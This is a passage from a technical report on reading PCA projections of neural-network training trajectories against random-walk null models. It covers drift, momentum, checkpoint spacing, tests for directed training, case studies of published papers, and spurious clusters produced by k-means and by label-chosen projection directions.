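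Momentum matters when choosing a null baseline. In one experiment, ResNet-50 was trained with a momentum of 0.9842, and PCA was run on stretches of 1,500 consecutive steps. Over that many steps, a pure random walk with the same momentum would have about 68% of its variance on the first component, compared with 61% for a walk without momentum (own arithmetic). Anyone who used the walk without momentum as the baseline would mistake the difference for a sign of directed training.

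### Drift

Now let every step contain the same small push of length $\mu$ in a fixed direction, on top of the random part. After $t$ steps the push has moved the walk by $\mu t$. The squared distances from the mean that this movement contributes add up to

$$\mu^2\sum_{t=1}^n (t-\bar t)^2 = \frac{\mu^2 n(n^2-1)}{12},$$

where $\bar t$ is the average time. The random part contributes $(n^2-1)/6$, as in the plain walk, and the cross terms average to zero. Dividing one by the other gives

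$$\frac{\text{variance from drift}}{\text{variance from noise}} = \frac{\mu^2 n}{2}.$$

With a drift of 10% ($\mu = 0.1$) over 1,000 steps, the ratio of drift variance to noise variance is 5, so the drift supplies 5/6 of the total variance, or about 83% (own derivation). Yet each step is nearly perpendicular to the drift, at an angle of about 84 degrees. Over 200 steps, the same drift and the noise would contribute equal variance.

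Even a very weak drift will dominate a random walk if the record is long enough, because steady and random movements spread at different rates. Palaeontologists use the same distinction for fossil series. *Random walk as a null model for high-dimensional morphometrics of fossil series* (2016) states that variance does not grow with the time interval under stasis, grows linearly for a random walk and grows quadratically for a trend.

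The first component explains even more of the variance than the drift does, about 93% in the example. The straight line that the drift traces over time has almost the same shape as the half-cosine of the random part (their squared correlation is 0.986), so PCA's first direction tilts slightly away from the drift and picks up much of the random part as well. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) measured shares of 68% to 83% for attention weights during grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. By the same calculation as in the example, drifts of only about 2% and 5% over 1,000 steps would give the two ends of that range (own arithmetic). Most of each step could therefore still be noise, even though these shares are larger than the plain walk's.

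Drift leaves the second component unchanged. The drift's line is antisymmetric about the midpoint of the record, lying as far below the mean at the start as above it at the end. The second cosine is symmetric about the midpoint, so it is orthogonal to the drift and remains an exact eigenvector with the same variance. Only the antisymmetric components mix with the drift, and the first one changes from a half-cosine towards a straight line (own derivation).

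With drift, the two components still form a U when plotted against each other, but its ends turn outwards. In the plain walk, both scores slow down near the two ends of the walk, and together they trace a parabola. With drift, the first score keeps changing there while the second levels off, so the tips of the U flatten. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw a similar small outward turn in ResNet-50's trajectory.

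In a long walk with drift, the first component picks out the drift, as a footnote in their paper says. The footnote dismisses drift as uninteresting because it also takes the remaining components to behave like a walk without drift. That isn't quite right, because the leading component of a walk without drift is a half-cosine, which the first component has already absorbed here. If the remaining components did behave that way, the second component would rise or fall steadily and there would be no U to turn outwards.

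### A pull towards a minimum

Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient pulls the weights back. The simplest model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that also loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its displacement from the minimum at each step:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

Suppose that the walk starts at the minimum. The pull is proportional to the distance, so at first it is negligible and the process behaves like a plain walk. Later the pull and the noise balance. If $R$ is the distance at which they do, a further step must leave $R^2$ unchanged on average, so $R^2 = (1-\alpha)^2R^2 + 1$, and

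$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$, this is about 7.1 step lengths. A free walk would get that far in about 50 steps, which is roughly when the pull starts to matter. By then the restrained walk has covered about 80% of the distance, and it approaches the full distance gradually (own arithmetic).

Such a process crosses the minimum repeatedly in one dimension but practically never returns to it in many dimensions. Each coordinate still fluctuates around zero, but the sum of thousands of squared coordinates hardly varies, so the walk moves over a sphere of radius $R$ around the minimum.

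The effect on PCA depends on $\alpha n$, the ratio of the record's length to the time the process takes to lose its correlation with earlier positions. The pull suppresses the slow oscillations that dominate a plain walk, because their periods are longer than this time. The first $\alpha n/\pi$ or so components then have similar variances, and only the variances of later components fall off as $1/k^2$. When many components have nearly equal variance, their order and the way they mix are random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted processes of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The curves were almost identical to those of a plain walk at $\alpha = 0.0001$, visibly began to deviate at 0.001, and were unrecognisable at 0.1.

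Training usually begins far outside the sphere. The walk then moves inwards, and its distance from the minimum shrinks by the fraction $\alpha$ at each step. Its projection looks like that of a walk with drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compare ResNet-50's consistent movement to this case.

### Steep and flat directions together

Real losses curve more in some directions than in others. In steep directions, where $\alpha$ is large, the walk soon stops spreading and only fluctuates, while in flat directions it keeps spreading. After enough steps, PCA therefore mostly shows the flattest directions, even if there are few of them.

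Suppose a walk takes 1,000 steps with equally strong noise in every direction, no pull in 1% of the directions and $\alpha = 0.1$ in the other 99%. The flat 1% contributes about ten times as much to the first component as all the steep directions together (own arithmetic). If the network has millions of weights, that 1% still has a high enough effective dimension to produce a clean parabola. The plot then shows movement mainly along the directions to which the loss is least sensitive, so it is a poor guide to how training reduced the loss.

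Onatski and Wang's later paper covers a mixture of this kind, with the pull spread evenly between zero and a maximum. As the maximum $\alpha n$ rises from 0 to 10, the first component's share falls from 61% to 38%, but the scores still resemble cosines. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulates 100 unrelated variables observed 100 times, some of which wander while others fluctuate around a fixed level. The first three components explain a spurious 38% of the variance.

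A random walk can produce the curve even when its steps are much smaller than the noise in the recorded positions. In their supplement, Onatski and Wang add independent noise to every recorded position of a walk and work out when the cosines disappear. With $n$ time points and $n$ dimensions, the $k$th cosine begins to emerge once the walk's steps in each coordinate are larger than $k\pi/n$ times the noise. For $n = 1{,}000$ and the first cosine, that is 0.3% of the noise. At twice this step size, the first component already has a correlation of about 0.87 with the cosine, although over the whole record the walk moves each coordinate by only about a fifth of the noise (own arithmetic), too little to notice in individual weights.

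### Shrinking steps and uneven checkpoints

Learning rates usually fall during training, which makes the steps smaller. As long as the steps stay perpendicular, the walk follows the same spiral but more and more slowly, so later positions are closer together. Because PCA gives every recorded position equal weight, these closely spaced positions shift the mean towards them and change the components.

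When the step length of a long walk falls exponentially to a tenth of its initial value, the shares of variance change little. The first two components explain about 63% and 15%, compared with 61% and 15% for equal steps. The shape changes much more. The U has a long arm for the early steps and a short, crowded arm for the late ones. On the first component, the starting point lies 2.8 times as far from the mean as the end does. The bottom of the U comes about 26% of the way through the record rather than at the midpoint (own calculation).

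Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found such long tails in the trajectories of both their linear image classifier and ResNet-50 throughout training. To test the explanation, they trained a linear regression with 10,000 weights on synthetic data, measured how fast its steps shrank, and generated a random walk whose noise decayed at the fitted rate. The projections of the random walk looked very similar to those of the regression.

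Unevenly spaced checkpoints have the same effect, because the movement between two saves counts as one step. Many researchers save often at the start of training and rarely later, which turns a plain walk into one with growing steps. If the gaps between saves grow exponentially to 100 times their initial length, the lopsided U above appears in reverse. Its bottom comes 74% of the way through the list of checkpoints, which is 29% of the way through training (own calculation).

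An analyst can move the apparent turning point by changing when checkpoints are saved, but a turn that reflects a real change in the network should stay at the same training step. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also warns about turning points in such plots and treats its own trend as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar inputs followed a matching trend.

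A null walk should have the same step lengths and checkpoint schedule as the real trajectory. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on token compression, uses a null walk that takes the real trajectory's step lengths in shuffled order and gives each step a random direction. This accounts for a few very large steps, but the shuffling removes any steady decline in step length. If the steps shrink over time, it is better to keep their order and randomise only the directions.

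Both effects also make the cosine content a weaker test, because a lopsided curve from a purely random walk matches the cosine less well. Onatski and Wang point out that, with a suitable choice of random process, the leading scores can take almost any shape. Cosines are therefore a warning sign, but a pattern without them may still be spurious.

| Process | Variance pattern | Component 2 against component 1 |
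|---|---|---|
| Walk in two or three dimensions | Varies from walk to walk | Jagged path, rotated |
| Walk with high effective dimension | 61%, 15%, then falling as $1/k^2$ | Parabola |
| Unequal noise | The same while the effective dimension stays high | Parabola, rougher as the effective dimension falls |
| Momentum | More on the first component, unless the walk is much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Slightly flatter parabola |
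| Drift | First component approaches 100% as $\mu^2n/2$ grows | U with its ends turned outwards |
| Equal pull in all directions | First $\alpha n/\pi$ or so components similar, then falling as $1/k^2$ | Parabola while $\alpha n$ is well below 1, irregular when it is large |
| Steep and flat directions | Flattest directions supply the leading components | Parabola, if there are enough flat directions |
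| Shrinking steps | Almost unchanged (63%, 15% for a tenfold decline) | Lopsided U, long early arm, crowded end |
| Checkpoints dense at the start | Almost unchanged | Lopsided U, crowded start, long late arm |

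## Which training trajectories differ from a random walk?

To show that training did something, an analyst needs a statistic that takes different values for training and for a random walk. The parabola, the large first component, and cosine content, the measure that researchers in molecular dynamics use, don't qualify.

### What cosine content misses

For component $k$ of a trajectory with $n$ snapshots and scores $y_k(t)$, the cosine content is

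$$c_k = \frac{\left(\sum_t y_k(t)\cos\frac{\pi k(t-1/2)}{n}\right)^2}{\frac n2\sum_t y_k(t)^2}.$$

It is 1 if the scores follow the random-walk cosine exactly and 0 if they are uncorrelated with it.

Now take a trajectory with no randomness at all, which moves in a straight line at constant speed. Its score on component 1 is a straight line over time. With $\theta$ running from 0 to $\pi$ over the record, the cosine content is

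$$\frac{\left(\int_0^\pi(\theta-\frac\pi2)\cos\theta\,d\theta\right)^2}{\int_0^\pi(\theta-\frac\pi2)^2d\theta\,\int_0^\pi\cos^2\theta\,d\theta} = \frac{4}{\frac{\pi^3}{12}\cdot\frac\pi2} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

A random walk with drift scores between 0.986 and 1, whatever the strength of the drift (own derivation). This range runs from pure diffusion to perfectly steady progress, and no real trajectory is clean enough to be placed within it.

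Cosine content is much more sensitive to uneven timing. A trajectory that jumps once at the midpoint and is otherwise still scores 0.81. One that approaches its destination exponentially over five time constants scores 0.69 (own arithmetic). But a random walk with shrinking steps also scores below 1, so a low value doesn't rule out diffusion either.

### Step lengths, halves and second runs

A better test compares the trajectory's variance shares with those of a random walk that has the same step lengths in the same order. In high dimensions this needs no simulation (own derivation). If $\ell_u$ is the distance between snapshots $u$ and $u+1$, and the steps are perpendicular, the inner products of the positions, measured from the first snapshot, are

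$$x_s\cdot x_t = \sum_{u<\min(s,t)}\ell_u^2.$$

Centring this matrix and computing its eigenvalues gives the variance shares expected under the null. The analyst needs one number per step, which is easy to record even for a network with billions of weights. Simulated walks are still useful for estimating the spread around those shares, particularly if the effective dimension is low.

Variance shares are slow to register a weak drift, however. It is more sensitive to cut the record in half and compare the two displacements. Let $A$ be the vector from the first snapshot to the middle one, and $B$ the vector from the middle one to the last. In a random walk, $A$ and $B$ are sums of different independent steps, so the cosine of the angle between them is zero on average, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt D$ for effective dimension $D$. With a drift of length $\mu$ per step and random steps of length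 1, it is

$$\cos(A,B) \approx \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu^2n}{2},$$

where $r$ is the ratio of drift variance to noise variance from the previous section (own derivation).

A drift of 1% over 1,000 steps gives $r = 0.05$. It raises the first component's share from 60.8% to 62.6%, which is easy to miss. It also raises the cosine between the halves to about 0.05, which is nearly five times its typical size in a random walk if the effective dimension is 10,000 (own arithmetic).

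The sign of the cosine can also indicate that a trajectory has settled around a minimum. Once it has, its positions at the start, middle and end, measured from that minimum, are nearly perpendicular vectors of equal length. $A$ and $B$ both contain the middle position, with opposite signs, so the cosine between them is about −0.5.

| Trajectory | Cosine content of component 1 | Cosine between the halves |
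|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1 | 0 |
| Drift and noise with equal variance | 0.994 | 0.5 |
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.986 | 1 |
| Settled around a minimum | Low and variable | −0.5 |

All the values are this report's own calculations for long records in high dimensions.

This would be a useful check on the grokking trajectories whose first components explain 68% to 83% of the variance. If drift alone produced those shares, the cosine between the halves should be roughly 0.2 at 68% and 0.6 at 83%, but if uneven noise did, it should be near zero (own arithmetic).

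Momentum can correlate the two halves of a random walk, because a random push just before the midpoint keeps moving the weights after it. With a momentum of 0.9842 and a record of 1,500 steps, this effect produces a cosine of about 0.05 between the displacements in the two halves (own arithmetic). Leaving a gap of a few hundred steps between the halves removes it.

Another option is to train the network a second time and measure how much of the second run's variance lies along the first run's components. For two unrelated random walks in $D$ dimensions, two components from one walk capture about $2/D$ of the other's variance, or 0.02% if $D$ is 10,000. The earlier warning about using components from a different run doesn't apply here, because the random-walk baseline is also computed with components from a different walk.

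The second run should start from the same weights and see the training data in a different order. Hidden units have no natural order, so two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same function with their units arranged differently, and their weight trajectories could then look unrelated. Comparing the networks' outputs on fixed inputs avoids this problem.

### Why shuffling time is too weak

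Shuffling the data is an obvious alternative, but most ways of doing it give a null that even a random walk would beat.

Shuffling the order of whole snapshots leaves the PCA components and their variance shares the same, because PCA ignores the order of the points. Only the line joining the points changes, from smooth to jagged. If the original curve is smoother than the shuffled ones, that shows only that successive snapshots lie close together, which is true of every random walk.

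Shuffling each weight's values separately destroys the correlations between weights as well as their order in time. With a thousand snapshots and millions of weights, every component of the shuffled data explains about 0.1% of the variance. The first component of a random walk explains 61%, so it would count as highly significant under this test.

A third version of the null shuffles the steps and adds them up again. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so every shuffled path ends where the real one did and keeps any drift. The test can show that the order of the steps matters, for instance because training changed direction, but it can't detect steady progress.

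To remove the direction and keep nearly everything else, one can flip the sign of each step at random. Each step keeps its length, its place in time and the axis along which it moved, so the null inherits both the decline in step length and the uneven noise. With momentum, the analyst should flip whole blocks of steps, each much longer than the time for which a kick lasts. (This null is the report's own suggestion for weight trajectories, though sign-flipping is an old device in statistics.)

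### A linear classifier and ResNet-50

In 2018, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the training trajectories of two image classifiers with a random walk. The first, a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, reached an accuracy of only 29.1%. The second, ResNet-50-v2, reached 71.5% after 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They left out batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of activations, because it could have confounded the analysis.

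They saved all the weights at every step for the first, middle and last 1,500 steps (the plots for the linear model give 1,000). They also saved ResNet-50's weights every 100 steps throughout training. ResNet-50's learning rate fell tenfold over the full run but barely changed within any of the short windows, so the schedule can't distort the curve much there.

PCA on 25 million weights was infeasible, so they first projected ResNet-50's weights onto 30,000 random directions. A random projection onto that many directions preserves distances well, although one onto only two makes a useless plot. The typical error in a squared distance is about 0.8% (own arithmetic). PCA scores depend only on distances, so the projection leaves the leading components nearly unchanged.

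At the start of training, the linear model's trajectory had more of its variance in the leading components than a random walk does, which indicates directed movement. By the middle, when training had largely converged, the distribution of variance across components had flattened except for the first, as it does for a random walk held near a minimum. In the last window, noise dominated the higher components.

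In the plotted curves, the linear model looked most like a random walk early in training, exactly when its variance shares showed the most directed movement. This can happen because drift does not change the second component and only turns the ends of the U outward.

People sometimes average a network's recent weights to get closer to a minimum. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulations show that this helps only after the walk has had time to move all the way around the sphere it is trapped on. Before that, all the snapshots lie on the same side of the minimum, and so does their average.

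ResNet-50's training trajectory stayed closer to a random walk than the linear model's did. Its distribution of variance across principal components generally matched the random walk's, though the first component explained more variance than in a random walk, especially at the end of training. The projected curves also looked less like a random walk's late in training.

Part of that excess comes from momentum, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's null left out. But they kept the momentum constant, so it can't explain why the excess was larger at the end of training. Either the weights were moving more consistently by then, or the noise had become concentrated in a few directions, in which case a single random walk can have an unusually large first component. They didn't measure the effective dimension of the steps, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Comparing the two halves of the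 last window would have helped.

### Transformers that turn towards a general solution

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* makes a more specific claim, about a turning point. It studies small transformers, the architecture used in language models, on a problem with two known solutions. Each input is a series of up to 16 examples. An example pairs a vector $x$ of eight numbers with a noisy value of $t\cdot x$, where $t$ is a hidden vector called the task. The network has to predict the next value from the earlier examples.

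The training tasks come from a fixed set of $M$. A network can memorise that set and work out which task fits the examples, or it can use ridge regression, which estimates $t$ from the examples and also works for tasks outside the set. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but this advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

The researchers trained 24 networks from the same initial weights, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768 and, beyond that, an unlimited supply. They saved 2,203 checkpoints of each network. For each checkpoint, they recorded predictions on 512 fixed sequences (8,192 numbers) rather than the weights, then ran a single PCA on all the networks together.

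Two components explained 27.5% of the variance. The 76% expected for a single random walk is the wrong baseline here, because this figure pools 24 trajectories. If the networks' outputs had followed 24 independent random walks from a common start, no two walks would share a direction, and the first two components would explain only about 7% of the pooled variance. If all 24 had followed the same walk, the figure would be 76% (own derivation, for steps of equal length in high dimensions). The networks therefore moved together far more than independent walks would. Some of this is expected, because they all started at the same point and had to reduce their errors on similar problems.

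The first component followed the loss on the fixed sequences, and the second followed the difference between memorising and ridge regression. For intermediate values of $M$, the curve bent towards ridge regression before turning towards the memorising solution. The researchers also plotted the predictions of the two ideal solutions on the same axes. They had left these points out of the PCA, so the components could not have adapted to them.

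The loss on unfamiliar tasks, which was used to confirm the turn, doesn't depend on PCA. For $M$ between 16 and 128, this loss first fell towards ridge regression's loss and then rose again as the network specialised. Its minimum coincided with the turning point on the second principal component.

The timing supports them as well. A random walk that moved equally far between checkpoints would turn halfway through the list, at around step 49,000 of 150,000 (own arithmetic). The minima came much earlier, at step 2,570 for $M=16$ and step 14,700 for $M=128$. The early timing is weak evidence, because a random walk would also turn early if outputs changed fastest at the start. It is harder to explain with a random walk why the turn came nearly six times later for $M=128$ than for $M=16$ with the same checkpoints, and why the loss on unfamiliar tasks moved with it.

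The predictions that contribute most to the second component provide another check. They are the ones based on only a few examples, especially the third, fourth and fifth in each series. Memorising and ridge regression give very different answers at these positions, but nearly the same estimate after a long series of examples.

The curves still depended on the choice of checkpoints. The main analysis combined checkpoints at equal intervals with others at logarithmic intervals, which are dense at the start. Logarithmic checkpoints alone gave similar curves. Equally spaced checkpoints alone gave curves different enough to suggest that other kinds of variation dominated. This is unsurprising because the turns came early in training. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the network with $M=16$ reaches its turn after about 26 of 1,501 checkpoints, so PCA gives that part of training almost no weight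 (own arithmetic).

The paper therefore has fairly strong evidence that the networks pass through ridge regression, but most of it doesn't come from the projected curve. The curve alone would justify much less confidence.

The paper also cites other uses of trajectory PCA in deep learning, including Mao and colleagues' *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold* (2024). A random walk can also appear low-dimensional, but independent walks don't share a manifold because they go in unrelated directions. The right null for a shared manifold is a set of walks with a common start and destination, because starting with uninformed predictions and ending with mostly correct ones is enough to make networks share at least one direction.

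### When a turning point marks a stage

The random walk's U turns at the middle of the record even though nothing in the walk changes there, but a process with real stages can produce the same shape. Suppose a network spends a third of the record at each of three points, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the moves from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$ are perpendicular and equally long. PCA puts 75% of the variance on the first component, which orders the points $A$, $B$, $C$, and 25% on the second, where $B$ is the extreme point (own derivation). The plot is therefore a V with the middle stage, $B$, at its tip.

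The tip stays at $B$ even if the network passes through $B$ quickly. If $A$ and $B$ each take up a tenth of the snapshots and $C$ takes up the rest, $B$ is still the extreme point on the second component. The first component then measures progress through the stages rather than training time.

The three-stage example shows that a curve's resemblance to a Lissajous figure is not enough reason to dismiss its turning points. PCA's turning points may also line up with the stages of any other process that develops in stages, but this conjecture is unproven and has only some empirical support.

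The opposite mistake is easy to make with samplers. The in-context regression study also measures a network's complexity with the local learning coefficient, which reflects how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. The study estimates this coefficient using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which explores the neighbourhood of a solution by taking gradient steps with added noise. A projection of the sampler's path can show a smooth curve, which an analyst might well mistake for drift in some hidden direction, even though the loss and every other large-scale measurement look stable.

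Diffusion alone can explain such a curve. With the settings in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, the term that holds the sampler near the trained weights reduces its displacement by about one part in eight million per step, or 0.05% over a chain of 4,000 steps (own arithmetic). Nothing else pulls the sampler back in flat directions, so PCA mostly shows a nearly free random walk there, which barely affects the loss.

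The learning coefficient gave mixed evidence for the turning points. For some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, it spiked near the step where the loss on unfamiliar tasks was lowest, as expected if the network were moving from a simple solution to a complex one. For larger values, the spike was weaker or absent. The researchers suggest that other changes in the network at that time may have hidden it.

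### Compressing a text into one vector

*Progressive Cramming* studies the trajectory of a single input vector to a trained language model whose weights are frozen. The researchers adjust the vector until the model reproduces the first token (a word or part of one) of a text. They then adjust the same vector until the model reproduces the first two tokens, then three, and so on until the model fails. The trajectory is the sequence of finished vectors, one per token.

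The paper describes these trajectories as low-dimensional because 30 to 100 components explain 99% of their variance in spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. A long random walk, however many dimensions it has, also needs only 61 components to reach 99%, which is within the paper's range.

The table compares three Llama models, all at the same learning rate, with a random walk that has equal steps and the same number of positions. The model figures are averages over texts, and the random-walk figures were calculated for this report.

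| Model | Tokens reproduced | Components for 99% | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 402 | 44 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 902 | 62 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,064 | 74 | 61 |

Only the smallest model's trajectory is lower-dimensional than a random walk, and even that is uncertain because its steps are far from equal. The paper describes the path as "dwell-and-leap", with long runs of easy tokens and an occasional hard one. If a few leaps account for much of the movement, a random walk with the same step lengths also needs fewer components than one with equal steps. The null with shuffled step lengths, described in the previous section, is therefore a better comparison for the small models than a walk with equal steps.

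Uneven steps can't explain the 8B model's excess in the same way. Averaged over all orders, uneven steps in perpendicular directions put at least as much variance on the leading components as equal steps do (own derivation). A null that shuffles the step order should therefore need about 61 components or fewer, but the 8B model needs more.

If a trajectory needs more principal components than a random walk to explain the same share of variance, its variance is less concentrated, as happens when part of each step cancels out later instead of accumulating. The extra components do not indicate direction. In one plotted 1,000-token trajectory of an 8B Llama model, the first two components explained 65.7% of the variance, compared with 76% for a random walk.

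Changing the learning rate has a larger effect than changing the model size, so size is probably not the main reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of components rises from 41 at the lowest learning rate to 74, 138 and 187 at higher ones, so the same model can fall well below the random walk or far above it. Pythia-1.4B, a much smaller model, goes from 16 to 63. Larger steps probably leave more jitter in each finished vector, and jitter spreads variance over many components.

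A path can also look low-dimensional because it has few recorded positions. In one experiment, the researchers added several tokens per stage instead of one. As they increased the number from 1 to 128, the components needed for 99% of the variance fell from 33 to 2.4, and they described the resulting path as lower-dimensional. But at 128 tokens per stage, a text of about 335 tokens gives only two or three finished vectors, and a path through so few points can't have many dimensions. At 32 tokens per stage there are between 11 and 12 vectors, so even a random walk would have at most about 10 components, and the real path needed 9.6 (own arithmetic).

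The paper warns against reading too much into the low dimension, which it describes as a property of the optimisation path and not of the set of vectors that work. The researchers started from one initial vector and reached perfect reproduction of the same text with several learning rates. The solutions were 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from each other as they were, on average, from the starting point. The average cosine between their displacements ranged from 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the model, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The runs therefore moved in partly similar directions, but most of each run's movement was not shared with the others. Projecting a second run onto the first is meant to reveal this kind of difference.

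They also tested whether different texts share a subspace. They fitted one set of 256 directions to 50 texts together, and a single vector in that subspace could then reproduce an average of 742 tokens. On 50 new texts, with the same directions, the average fell to 8.7. A subspace that fits the data it was computed from can be almost useless on new data, as Moore and Ahmed found for random walks.

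Some PCA directions that explained very little variance were also essential to the task. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 83 components explained 99% of the variance in the main experiment, but when the researchers rebuilt the vectors from only that many components, the model could no longer reproduce the text almost perfectly. It needed substantially more components to do so.

The best evidence that these paths reflect the text comes from a measurement that doesn't use PCA. For each new token, the researchers compared the number of optimisation steps needed with the token's surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the token is under the frozen model. They didn't compare running totals, because two totals that both keep growing will correlate almost perfectly whether or not they are related. The same problem makes a random walk look directed. The per-token rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59 in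 four models, and it was positive for all 50 texts. Controlling for the token's position in the text raised it to between 0.49 and 0.66.

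## How can a projection show clusters in data that have none?

When PCA is applied to a random walk, the projected points form an arc but are unevenly spaced along it. The first score follows half a cosine wave, which changes slowly near its two extremes and quickly in between, so snapshots taken at equal intervals pile up at both ends of the axis. A plot of the first score alone will therefore show two groups.

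### Stages in a random walk

The first score can be written as $A\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ increases evenly from 0 to $\pi$ over the record. The share of snapshots with scores more than $cA$ from zero is $(2/\pi)\arccos c$, which equals one half at $c = 0.71$. Half the snapshots therefore fall in the outer 29% of the range, with a quarter of all snapshots at each end. In a histogram with ten equal bins, each end bin holds 20% of the snapshots and each of the two middle bins holds 6% (own arithmetic). The histogram has two clear peaks even though the walk never settled anywhere.

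k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, splits points into $k$ groups so as to minimise the sum of their squared distances from their group's mean. With $k=3$ on the first score of a long walk, it returns the first 37% of the record, the next 26% and the last 37% (own calculation). It would be easy to describe the short middle group as a transition between an early stage and a late one.

Clustering the full positions instead of the scores doesn't help. Since squared distances in a high-dimensional walk are proportional to the time between points, the best split consists of $k$ consecutive stretches of equal length, which leaves $1/k$ of the variance within the groups (own derivation). K-means will return unbroken stages for any number of stages the analyst asks for, and the result looks convincing because the algorithm had no information about time.

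Steady progress weakens the effect. If a trajectory moves in a straight line at constant speed, its scores are evenly spread and their histogram is flat.

Since k-means always returns $k$ groups, statisticians use the gap statistic to decide whether the groups are worth reporting. Let $W_k$ be the sum of squared distances that remains inside $k$ groups. The analyst computes it for the real data and for many reference data sets without clusters, usually points scattered evenly over the same range, and takes

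$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{average of } \log W_k^{\text{ref}} - \log W_k.$$

The rule is to choose the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the next one minus a standard error. Splitting a single one-dimensional Gaussian cloud in two removes 64% of the variance, while splitting evenly scattered points in two removes 75%. The gap therefore falls by 0.37 from $k=1$ to $k=2$, and the rule correctly gives one cluster (own arithmetic).

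The usual gap statistic, however, fails on the random walk. For the first score of a walk of 1,000 positions, the gap is −0.41 with one cluster, −0.13 with two and −0.04 with three, so the rule gives at least three clusters (own calculation). This happens because the statistic compares the scores with evenly scattered points, and a walk's scores are more bunched than that even when it has no clusters. Using random walks matched to the real trajectory as the reference data fixes the problem. A plain walk then has a gap near zero for every $k$.

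### Directions chosen with the labels

Plots of activations from separate inputs can mislead when the analyst uses labels to choose the axis, even though these activations don't crowd at turning points. With two classes of inputs, such as true and false statements, a natural choice of axis is the direction from one class mean to the other.

Suppose that the activations are pure noise, with $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and that the analyst assigns $m$ points to each class at random. Each class mean has variance $1/m$ in every coordinate, so the difference between the two means has variance $2/m$ in every coordinate and a squared length of about $2d/m$. When the analyst projects the points onto that difference, the class means lie

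$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{m}}$$

apart. The standard deviation within each class is still about 1, because in Gaussian data the deviations from a class mean are independent of the mean (own derivation). For $d = 4{,}096$, the width of the activations in Llama-3.1-8B, and $m = 100$, the separation is about 9 standard deviations. The plot shows two compact clouds with a wide empty space between them.

The clouds disappear when new data is projected onto the same direction. That direction was fitted to the chance positions of the first 200 points, so held-out points from both classes project to around the same place.

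Held-out points also reveal a real difference that the original plot can hide. If the true class means lie $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the separation is $\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 2d/m}$ on the points that determined the direction and $\Delta^2/\sqrt{\Delta^2+2d/m}$ on new ones. The table gives both separations for 4,096 dimensions, in standard deviations (own calculation).

| Points per class | Noise, same points | Noise, held-out | True difference of 3, same points | True difference of 3, held-out |
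|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

With 100 points per class, a substantial real difference raises the value only from 9.1 to 9.5, a change too small to see by comparing the two plots.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the effective dimension $D$, computed from their variances, replaces $d$ in the noise formula (own derivation). If $D$ is 50, a hundred points per class give a spurious separation of only 1. The size of the spurious separation therefore depends on how the variance is distributed as well as on the width of the layer.

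A linear probe fitted to separate the classes can do even better on noise than the difference of means. The probe computes $w\cdot x + b$ and assigns the class by its sign. It has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, so it can fit $w\cdot x_i + b = y_i$ exactly for $d+1$ points in general position (no unlucky alignments), whatever their labels $y_i$ of +1 and −1. Any labelling of 4,097 such points in 4,096 dimensions is therefore linearly separable. For the 200 noise points above, each class even projects to a single point along some direction, with the two points about 8.8 noise standard deviations apart (own calculation).

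Perfect accuracy on the fitted points remains possible with somewhat more than $d+1$ points. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, recall an explicit threshold on the number of points per dimension for randomly labelled Gaussian points. Below the threshold, a flat boundary separates the classes with high probability, and above it none does. The threshold is two if the boundary may pass arbitrarily close to the points, and lower if it must leave a margin.

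The held-out points have to be independent of the others. Two tokens from the same sentence may have similar activations, so the analyst should hold out whole texts rather than individual tokens. For a training trajectory, holding out every second snapshot achieves very little, because each held-out snapshot lies right between two that remain.

### Searching for an interesting view

An analyst can also produce false clusters without using labels, by searching for a projection that looks interesting. In projection pursuit, the analyst chooses an index, a number meant to be high for interesting projections, and searches for the direction that maximises it. Cui and Zhou (2019), in *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data*, note that PCA is the special case in which the index is variance. Other indices measure how far the projected points depart from a Gaussian distribution.

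The Gaussian became the standard of dullness because of a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and let both numbers grow. The theorem has two conditions, which must hold for some fixed $\sigma$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$:

- the share of points with $\big|\,\|x_i\|^2 - \sigma^2 d\,\big| > \varepsilon d$ goes to zero, so nearly all points have about the same length;
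- the share of pairs with $|x_i\cdot x_j| > \varepsilon d$ goes to zero, so nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular.

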